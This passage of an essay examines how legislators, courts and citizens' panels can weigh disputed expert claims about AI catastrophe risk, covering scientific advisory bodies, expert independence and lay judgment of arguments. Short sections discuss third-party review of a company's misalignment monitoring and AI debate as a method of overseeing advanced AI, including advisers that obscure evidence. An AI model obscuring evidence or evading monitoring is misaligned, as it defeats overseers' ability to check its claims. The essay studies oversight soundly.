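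The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised an objection that applies even to questions of value. Once members have spent days learning about an issue, they no longer think like the public they were drawn from. Citizens who disagree with them are then asked to defer to people they didn't choose, much as Hardwig asks laypeople to defer to experts. The Oregon review largely avoids this problem, because voters read the statement and then decide for themselves.

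The French division also worked because scientists broadly agree on how to count emissions. Suppose a panel on AI decided that society should accept no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. In the 2023 study, the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%, which would let companies carry on, while the concerned group's was 20%, twenty times the limit. Even with a limit set by citizens, the decision would depend on who supplied the estimate.

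Deciding how much evidence is enough also mixes questions of fact with questions of value. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. METR faced such a choice when it reviewed Anthropic. It thought the company's claim of low risk was probably right, but found the case for it far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Whether a best guess is good enough for releasing a model is a question about values, but citizens can't answer it sensibly without knowing what better tests would cost, how long they would take and whether anyone knows how to build them.

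In the Brussels case, jurors might want an electricity system to protect people who depend on medical equipment at home. That is a value judgement, but the jurors would have to reconsider it if an engineer told them that the system can't identify those homes without collecting everyone's health data. Citizens and specialists may therefore need to meet several times, which is hard to fit into two weekends.

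The division is also hard to maintain in proposals to let citizens slow AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, observe that evaluators working for AI companies now judge models against risk limits that the companies define. They argue that this can't reassure rival companies or governments, and favour a citizens' assembly independent of both. Such an assembly could legitimately choose stricter limits. But to know whether a company had crossed one, it would have to decide which evaluators to believe, which is Goldman's problem of a novice choosing between two experts.

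A legislature could reduce the difficulty by asking a panel for conditional answers. The panel might say what it would permit if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, 1% or 10%, how much doubt about those figures it would tolerate, and which harms it counts as catastrophic. Carlsmith's last premise, that humanity losing power would be a catastrophe, would be a good subject for the panel. Legislators would then know what informed citizens wanted under each forecast, and could hold experts to account for the forecasts they defended.

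## Relying on standing scientific bodies, and whether their experts are independent

A citizens' panel disbands after a few days and has to rely on others for forecasts. Legislatures and courts can turn to a *standing scientific body*, a permanent organisation that reads the research, consults specialists and explains the results to decision makers.

The main advantage of a standing scientific body is that it has to learn a long argument only once. García Martínez started again with each of the 70 or more parliamentarians she briefed. A permanent office could work out what instrumental convergence means and which objections to it have answers, then explain this to every new member who asks. It could also keep a record of what the experts predicted three years earlier. Levy wants widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims, and an office that serves all parties might become such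 an institution.

However, somebody has to choose the specialists, and most of the people who rely on them can't tell whether they are right.

### Two offices for legislators

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice without depending on the executive branch. Congressional committees requested the studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. For each major study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of academics, industry representatives and others with a stake in the subject. Panel members criticised the plan and the drafts, but they did not have to agree and did not control the text. The staff wrote the report, which set out several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one, and sent it to outside reviewers.

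This was a sensible way to handle disagreement because the staff could describe a dispute without negotiating wording that every panel member would accept, and legislators kept the choice of policy. In 1983, for example, the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they began with Congress's own budget. The OTA cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said its reports often arrived too late to be useful and that other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, partly because of its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, arguing that Congress was giving up unbiased advice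 on science. Congress withdrew the money anyway, and the office closed in September 1995 despite having a board split equally between the parties.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started in 1989 and still exists, perhaps because it is smaller and less ambitious than the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was. It is best known for POSTnotes, briefings of about four pages. An adviser interviews researchers, companies, officials and campaigners, writes a draft and sends it to outside experts for review. The notes make no recommendations. An MP with a handful of staff can read four pages, while most would read less than that of a long OTA report. But four pages leave little room to explain why experts disagree about a six-step argument.

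### Two international reports on AI

Governments have set up two international bodies to summarise the science of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report in July.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
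|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for it | The UN General Assembly set it up in 2025 |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | The opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general |
| Who writes it | A team of over 30, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Selection | Britain chose Bengio; more than 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers, who comment on drafts | UN bodies reviewed over 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved 40 for three years |
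| Who answers for the text | Bengio, as chair | The panel as a whole |
| Policy | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" |

The Safety Report does not claim that everyone involved agrees, and its disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. Where the evidence is thin, the report gives a range of possibilities. For example, it says that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The first edition did the same for loss of control, reporting that some experts considered it implausible, others likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This was accurate but not very useful to a legislator, who would also want to know how many experts held each view and which premise they disagreed about.

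The UN panel claims more agreement, saying its report represents "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, but readers can't tell from this general disclaimer which members had doubts, or about what.

Experts summarizing research can also explain conflicting evidence too quickly. The panel cites American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that AI's effects depend on a country's institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, and economists dispute how much of the fall AI caused.

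The panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% could both sign these statements. That helps a panel reach consensus, but a legislator can learn little from the consensus about the size of the risk.

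### The vote, and Bengio's two roles

The General Assembly approved the UN panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Desmarais in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's authority and expertise, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI.

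Lovelace's objection seems exaggerated, since the panel can't regulate anything and two of its members are American academics. But the panel's work touches on policy. The report suggests that a Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General may help countries that lack the means to develop AI. In a United Nations press release (2026), Ressa says that the risks to societies, security and "our species" are too high, which is partly a value judgement. The lopsided vote doesn't settle any of this, because it measured governments' support for a panel that had not yet published anything.

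The second edition of the Safety Report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first edition covered. Someone who thinks these are the main problems could fairly complain that the choice of subjects favours people worried about catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues answer that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, and that the UN panel and others cover the rest.

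Bengio's position matters more for independence. The UK government commissioned him to chair the Safety Report, and he now co-chairs the UN panel. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and founded LawZero, a non-profit working on safer AI, so he has taken a side in the dispute that both reports are meant to describe. Mila, the research institute he founded, jointly runs the Safety Report's secretariat with a British government agency. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN panel. Both reports use the term "evidence dilemma" for the policymaker's problem that waiting for good evidence may mean acting too late. A minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two separate findings.

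In Bengio's defence, a chair with no opinion about AI risk would probably not have thought about it much. He also works with people who disagree with him. The Safety Report's contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology and that predictions of superintelligence are misguided, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft. The printed list of nominating countries includes China, though not the United States. Still, governments could easily have found different people to lead the two reports, and agreement between the reports would then have meant more.

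### The judges' manual

American judges have had a standing guide to science since 1994, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. It explains fields such as epidemiology and engineering to judges who must decide whether expert testimony is reliable. The Federal Judicial Center, the research office of the federal courts, now produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) came out on 31 December 2025 with new guides to eyewitness identification, computer science and AI.

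James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest US military appeals court, and the law professor Laurie Hobart wrote the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Like the other guides, it is meant to help judges identify issues that experts commonly dispute and reach their own informed view. In a 2023 introduction to AI for federal judges, Baker, Hobart and a colleague advised judges to ask what a system was designed to do, what data its developers trained it on and how accurate it is. These are good questions about a face-recognition match, because someone can test the system on known faces. They would have helped much less in *Musk v. OpenAI* if the judge had needed to assess a forecast of human extinction.

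The AI guide attracted little controversy compared with the one on climate science. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the climate chapter. They complained that its authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, appeared to have consulted nobody who disagreed with mainstream climate science. They also objected to its treatment of *attribution science*, which estimates how far human activity caused a particular change or event, because this could help people suing energy companies. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Section of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that the centre's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied eight days later, in a single sentence, that the centre had omitted the chapter. Justice Elena Kagan's foreword still mentioned climate science.

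Attorneys General of 21 States (2026) then asked the National Academies to remove the chapter from their own version. The Academies kept it at first. According to Eos, Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, replied that an oversight committee and a separate group of anonymous reviewers, both including judges and scientists, had checked it. In June, another group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to Rosenberg to oppose the removal. But in August the Academy took the chapter down too, after President Trump threatened the Academies' funding, as Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. In *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), the National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how the chapter was produced and said the review is "not about the validity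 of climate science".

The complaint about missing dissenters is weak where it concerns the basic science. David Faigman, a law school dean, compared including them to asking opponents of vaccination to help write a guide to the measles vaccine. The attorneys general wanted the chapter to cite experts behind a 2025 Department of Energy report, which five climate contrarians wrote and many scientists criticised. Almost no active climatologists doubt that human activity contributes to warming, according to Anderson's survey figures. In Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, Wentz and Horton argue that it would be unethical to suppress scientific information because some litigants find it inconvenient.

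The complaint about the chapter's authorship is much stronger. In April, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) suggested that Michael Burger may have ghostwritten parts of it. Burger runs the Columbia centre that Wentz and Horton are affiliated with, and also works with a law firm that represents cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) describes emails that the House committee released in September. The Academies had invited Burger to write the chapter in 2022 and suggested basing it on an article he had written with Wentz and Horton. He disclosed his legal work, and the overseeing committee decided that he should not be an author. He agreed, but kept helping to draft and edit the chapter, in his own words "behind the scenes".

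Pielke is a longstanding critic of how scientists and campaigners use climate research, the House committee has a Republican majority, and the chapter did acknowledge the earlier article in a footnote. Even so, judges would reasonably want to know that a lawyer for one side had helped to write their neutral guide, especially on attribution, where the overseeing committee had warned Wentz and Horton that bias might surface and that tracing climate harms to specific sources was difficult. Wentz and Horton say that their chapter met the same standards as every other, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*. The external reviewers may well have caught any scientific errors, but the lawyer's role should still have been disclosed.

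The Federal Judicial Center handled the withdrawal badly too. Rosenberg's one-sentence letter identified no error, so a judge with a climate case could not tell from it which parts of the chapter to distrust. Correcting the section on attribution, or publishing a critical reply beside it, would have left judges better informed than removing the whole chapter of 80 or more pages.

### When agreement counts as evidence

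The number of experts involved, which defenders of all these bodies point to, means little if the experts copy one another, as Goldman's example of a guru's followers shows.

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of the true claims in her field and 40% of the false ones. Her endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A second expert who is just as good and works independently doubles the odds again, to four times their original value. But if the second expert endorses whatever the first one does, then once she has endorsed a claim, he will too, whether or not it is true. His endorsement therefore leaves the odds at twice their original value.

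Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that it is often a bad idea for novices to side with whichever view more experts hold. But he thinks opinions that depend on one another can still add something, and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. One defense of Coady's conclusion is that an expert who follows another may be good at judging whom to follow. Suppose the first expert's endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true, and the second then endorses it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second expert relies heavily on the first, but his agreement still multiplies the odds by 1.5, to three times their original value.

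Goldman asks only for partial independence, and he could reply that this follower is using some judgment of his own. He and Coady therefore differ less in practice than it first appears. Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and illustrates it with economists' work on *information cascades*. If two diners in a row choose the same restaurant, the third may sensibly ignore her own slight preference for the one next door, and so may everyone after her. The restaurant fills up, but the size of the crowd reflects only what the first two diners knew. A long list of signatures on a statement about AI could come about in the same way, whichever side organised it.

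### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much independent information a group provides. If there are n experts, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, then:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

The formula comes from averaging. If each expert's error has a variance of v, the average of n correlated estimates has a variance of v × (1 + (n − 1) r) / n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. For 40 experts whose errors correlate at 0.5:

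40 / (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 40 / 20.5 ≈ 1.95

| Experts on the panel | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number can't exceed 1 / r however large the panel is, so recruiting more people from the same community soon stops helping, and recruiting from a different one helps more. If the 40 experts came equally from two communities, with a correlation of 0.5 within each and none between them, the effective number would rise to 3.8. Four experts from four unrelated communities would have an effective number of 4.

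The UN panel has 40 members, but 0.5 is only an example. Nobody can measure r for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers. The formula is about shared errors, not shared opinions. Climate scientists agree largely because they have all seen good evidence from thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Two AI experts who put the risk at 1% and 50% disagree, but both estimates could be too high because they rely on the same mistaken premise.

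### Shared ties on every side

Legislators can at least look for ties that might produce shared errors. Shared funding is an obvious tie among people worried about catastrophe. The Safety Report's writers include staff of Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy has funded both organisations, as well as the 2023 collaboration on AI risk. A researcher at a safety organisation who concluded that the danger was imaginary might lose a grant, many friends and the reason for their job. People with these ties can still be right, but a legislator should hesitate to count each organisation as a separate source.

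Industry has at least as much influence. The UN panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and many of their researchers own shares in the firms they work for. The panel includes Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at Salesforce. Its members serve in a personal capacity, which should stop employers from giving them instructions, but this does not remove financial interests or assumptions picked up over years at a company.

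Sceptics also have ties, such as LeCun's long career at Meta. Narayanan and Kapoor worked together at Princeton and co-wrote a book and a long essay, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers. Academics who study AI's present harms also tend to attend the same conferences and apply to the same foundations, and they may lose attention and funding if governments concentrate on the risk of extinction.

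However, experts with shared training don't always reach the same conclusions. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton in Toronto and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, yet he rejects their warnings about AI. Staff should therefore not guess r from experts' CVs. It would be more useful to ask each expert how they came to their view, and whether anyone with the same employer or funder has publicly reached the opposite one.

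### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Experts from different communities can still make the same mistake if they all depend on the same company for evidence. The UN panel points out that AI developers largely design their own safety tests and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how hard this is to fix. In its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR tentatively agreed that the risk was low, relying solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The internal report included examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker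 than the public evidence suggested. Someone who reasoned well from the public version alone could have reached a more reassuring conclusion.

METR has since gained much better access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

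Anthropic's reason is serious. If faster AI research is itself dangerous, publishing the methods could increase the risk. But the secrecy also protects the company from competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has.

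METR's findings do not look like those of a captured auditor. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings partly answer Gyges, but evaluators can criticise a company and still share its assumptions about which dangers matter and how to test for them. Sceptics of catastrophic risk may worry about this as much as people who want a stricter regulator.

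Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgment on difficult questions. The scientists could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra notes that people outside the industry have different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain less from rapid progress, but she accepts that trade secrets will prevent full disclosure. For evidence that has to stay secret, a legislature could copy the courts, which sometimes let outside experts examine confidential documents under an order not to reveal them. Several scientists from different communities could read METR's unredacted report and publish whether they agreed with its conclusions.

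### Choosing the members

Legislatures can make a standing body more independent by changing how it chooses its members. One model is commercial arbitration, in which each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. An AI panel could take equal numbers of nominees from people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't, and let the nominees agree on a chair. Neither side could then easily say its opponents had picked the whole panel. But the AI dispute has more than two sides, and the nominees may be the most stubborn people available. The method also works badly when the evidence is lopsided. If the attorneys general had named half the climate chapter's authors, judges would have read about an even split among scientists that does not exist.

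Drawing lots among qualified people would avoid this, because the panel would roughly reflect the field. The UN could have screened its 2,600 candidates for competence and then drawn the 40 members at random within each region. A lottery stops the organisers from favouring their friends, but somebody still has to define who is qualified. A pool of researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences would probably be less worried than a pool of AI safety researchers. Small panels can also miss minority views. If 10% of the pool holds a view, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of including nobody who holds it. For a panel of 40, the chance is about 1.5%.

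Disclosure of interests is simpler, and every scientific body should require it, but it is easy to overrate. Burger told the manual's organisers about his lawsuits, but judges still did not learn that he was helping with the text. The rule should therefore cover everyone who drafts or edits, not just the named authors. Readers also have trouble adjusting for the interests they learn about. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

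Published dissents would be most useful to a legislator who wants to understand a dispute. Appeal court judges regularly explain why they disagree with the majority. Members of an AI panel could do the same for each of Carlsmith's premises, and the panel could report how many members took each side instead of using a phrase like "broad consensus". A lone dissenter might get as much press coverage as the other 39 members together, and members might exaggerate their differences to please the people who nominated them. The panel could reduce both risks by requiring every dissenter to name the disputed premise, cite evidence and state what would change their mind.

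A legislature could combine these remedies. It might let several camps nominate candidates, have a committee from neighbouring sciences remove the unqualified ones, and draw the members by lot from the rest, with some places reserved for people outside AI. It could fund the body for longer than one parliamentary term, so that a new majority could not close it as easily as Congress closed the OTA. It could also require the body to publish its dissents before any government saw the draft, which would make a one-sentence withdrawal much harder.

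## Can lay people tell a sound argument from a persuasive one?

Published dissents help only those legislators who can tell a good objection from a well-written one. Checking an argument step by step, hearing opposing experts in court and convening a citizens' panel all depend on this ability. Goldman and Anderson assume that lay people mostly lack it when the argument is technical, so they propose that lay people judge the experts instead.

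There is a reasonable case that lay people can judge arguments well. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people reason better when they evaluate other people's arguments than when they produce their own, so open disagreement tends to improve the outcome. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people to rate arguments about political questions such as whether abortion should be legal. Participants rated the good arguments above those that contradicted themselves or merely appealed to authority, but whether they already agreed with the claim being argued could affect their ratings more than the quality of the argument did.

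### Thinking one has understood

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The argument that humans could lose control of AI describes a mechanism, so it is the kind of thing people tend to think they understand better than they do.

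Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people. They also tested whether power makes it worse. In one study, some students imagined choosing a flatmate and others imagined badly needing a room. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had little effect on this illusion, though this is only weak evidence about ministers.

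The illusion shows that people can't easily tell how much they have understood, not that they accept bad arguments. A legislator who wrongly believes they have followed all six steps has no reason to ask about the fourth. A simple precaution is to have members explain a step in their own words before they rely on it.

Clear writing can make lay readers overconfident in their judgment of a claim. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave 73 German adults four real articles about health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two articles came from the popular press and two from publications for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their understanding and were less likely to want an expert's advice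 than after reading the expert ones.

This easiness effect also appeared when the researchers only replaced technical terms with familiar words. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports that it occurs even when the source is obviously not credible. Telling readers that a claim is disputed, or that the subject is very complex, weakens the effect without removing it. In the paper's own experiment, 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change read easy and difficult texts for and against that view. Easy writing made a difference only when the text agreed with them.

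Many of these experiments used invented claims so that participants would have no prior opinion. They therefore show that easy texts persuade people, but they don't show that readers of easy texts are wrong more often. Still, a legislator who reads a clear four-page briefing may feel ready to decide without learning anything that would help them spot a mistake in it. Putting the main objection on the first page would probably help.

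### Explaining why experts disagree

When two experts contradict each other, a lay person has to decide why. If one of them is biased, it makes sense to look at the experts' financial interests. If one is incompetent, credentials matter more. If the subject is hard, both may be honest and competent, and it makes sense to look for better evidence.

In 2018 Branden Johnson and Nathan Dieckmann published a survey experiment in which 453 Americans rated the likelihood of five explanations for scientific disputes: the complexity of the problem, self-interest, values, competence, and the choice of theories and methods. On average, respondents thought all five were likely. They rated competence and methods as the most likely and self-interest and values as the least, but did not distinguish competence from methods, or self-interest from values.

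In the AI dispute, the two groups in the 2023 collaboration differed partly in their methods of reasoning. A listener who can't separate method from competence may wrongly conclude that one side is bad at its job.

### What judges understand

In a study published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the four factors that *Daubert* suggested for screening expert evidence. Most of the judges said the factors were useful. The researchers then asked the judges how they would apply each one and scored the answers.

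| *Daubert* factor | Judges who clearly understood it |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability (whether a test could show the claim is wrong) | 6% |
| Error rate | 4% |
| Peer review | 71% |
| General acceptance | 82% |

The judges understood the two factors that concern other scientists' opinions far better than the two that concern the science itself. Many may have been judging the experts while believing they were judging the argument. The survey is 25 years old, though, and a judge who can't explain falsifiability in an interview might still notice that nobody has tested a claim.

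Experiments suggest that many lay people would not notice flaws in an expert's study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, by the psychologist Margaret Kovera, reviews three decades of these experiments. In one, judges read about a psychologist who planned to testify about her own study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one that had no control group, had a *confound* (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or was run in a way that could have let the experimenter's expectations influence the participants. The quality of the study did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony.

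Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. Ninety-five percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, however good the study was. They rarely planned to ask about its design in cross-examination, and when they did, they criticised the sound study as often as the flawed ones. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on opponents to find the weak step in an argument, because even a lawyer with a strong incentive to find a flaw may attack the wrong thing without a scientist's help.

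Jurors may trust bad evidence more because a judge has admitted it. Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, describe an experiment in which people rated expert evidence as better and more persuasive if they believed a judge had screened it. They also recount the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a Texas jury convicted of murdering his children by setting fire to their home. Arson experts testified that signs at the scene proved the fire was deliberate. No one had tested whether such signs distinguish arson from an accident. A month after the conviction, a leading organisation of fire investigators published a summary of tests showing that they do not. Willingham's appeals lasted twelve years, but nobody asked a court to reconsider the experts' testimony before Texas executed him in 2004.

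### What jurors notice

Mock jurors miss the same flaws that judges and lawyers miss. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to protect jurors from bad science. Kovera's review shows that these safeguards work only sometimes.

| Safeguard | Flaw in the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientifically informed cross-examination | No control group | Jurors noticed the problem |
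| Scientifically informed cross-examination | The study measured the wrong thing | No help |
| Scientifically informed cross-examination | An unreliable psychological test | No help |
| Opposing expert | A flawed study | Jurors doubted both experts |
| Opposing expert with a visual demonstration | A flawed study | Jurors noticed the problem |

The last two rows are especially useful for a legislature. When an opposing expert simply criticised the study, jurors became more sceptical of everyone, whether or not the criticism was good. They used the criticism well when the expert took them through each flaw on a screen and explained how it undermined the conclusion. An expert who simply tells a committee that a colleague's work is unsound may therefore only damage both their reputations. A committee could require critics to identify the faulty step and show how the fault affects the conclusion.

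Real juries may do better than these experiments imply. Hans and Saks report that several studies compared verdicts in medical malpractice trials with confidential assessments by neutral physicians, and generally found that the two agreed. Real jurors have days to listen and can discuss the case with each other. But some malpractice cases depend on whose account of events is more believable, which jurors can judge without understanding the medicine.

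### AI systems that argue before a human judge

AI safety researchers have also tested lay judgment, because the plan to supervise advanced AI through debate depends on it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the plan in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

The first experiments with debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw often did little better with debate than when answering alone. These experiments used models that are now far behind the frontier, but the difference in results still matters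 because debaters who can quote a hidden text give the judge new facts. In most public disputes, both sides have read the same papers and disagree about what they imply.

Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges often go wrong in this setting because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence.

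### Debates about COVID-19

None of those experiments looked at what judges already believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from an initial pool of 650. Participants judged whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

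Participants first gave an answer and their confidence in it. They then heard either two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers or one copy argue for an assigned answer. Both formats had three rounds, and participants could ask questions. The AI systems had reference sources to cite. Afterwards, participants answered again. There were 448 sessions in each format.

| Correct answers | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after | Gap afterwards |
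|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single adviser, who left mainstream participants less accurate than before. Accuracy was higher with debate than with the single adviser by 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 points for sceptics. The paper's abstract presents these gaps as the groups' improvements, which makes debate look much more useful to people with mainstream views. The sceptics' gap could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and so could the apparent difference between the groups in how much they benefited from debate (p = 0.13).

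The single-adviser sessions also show that correct advisers were more persuasive than incorrect ones. Of the participants who started with the wrong answer, 75% changed their minds when a correct adviser contradicted them. Of those who started with the right answer, 51% changed their minds when an incorrect adviser contradicted them (61% of mainstream participants and 39% of sceptics).

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always states 50% confidence scores 0.25 (0.5²). Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Their confidence was therefore only slightly more accurate after a debate than if they had said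 "50%" every time, and it was less accurate than that after hearing a single adviser.

The comparison gives debate an advantage because someone argues for the truth in every debate, but in only half of the single-adviser sessions. Legislators rarely have an adviser who is wrong half the time, so they need to know whether debate helps them more than an adviser who is usually right.

### When the adviser is usually right

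Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something close to this with 192 people. Each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

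Participants who read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did worse than the chatbot, which got 75% right, though the first group's gap could also be chance. Participants could therefore have done as well or better by accepting every answer the chatbot gave. Reading both arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. Reading both also made confidence less accurate overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329, the reverse of what Rahman and colleagues found for debate. In a full debate, unlike here, each side answers the other, which may explain why the results differ.

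This is good evidence for deferring to an adviser who is known to be reliable. It doesn't help much with Goldman's problem, where two advisers disagree and the novice doesn't know how often either is right.

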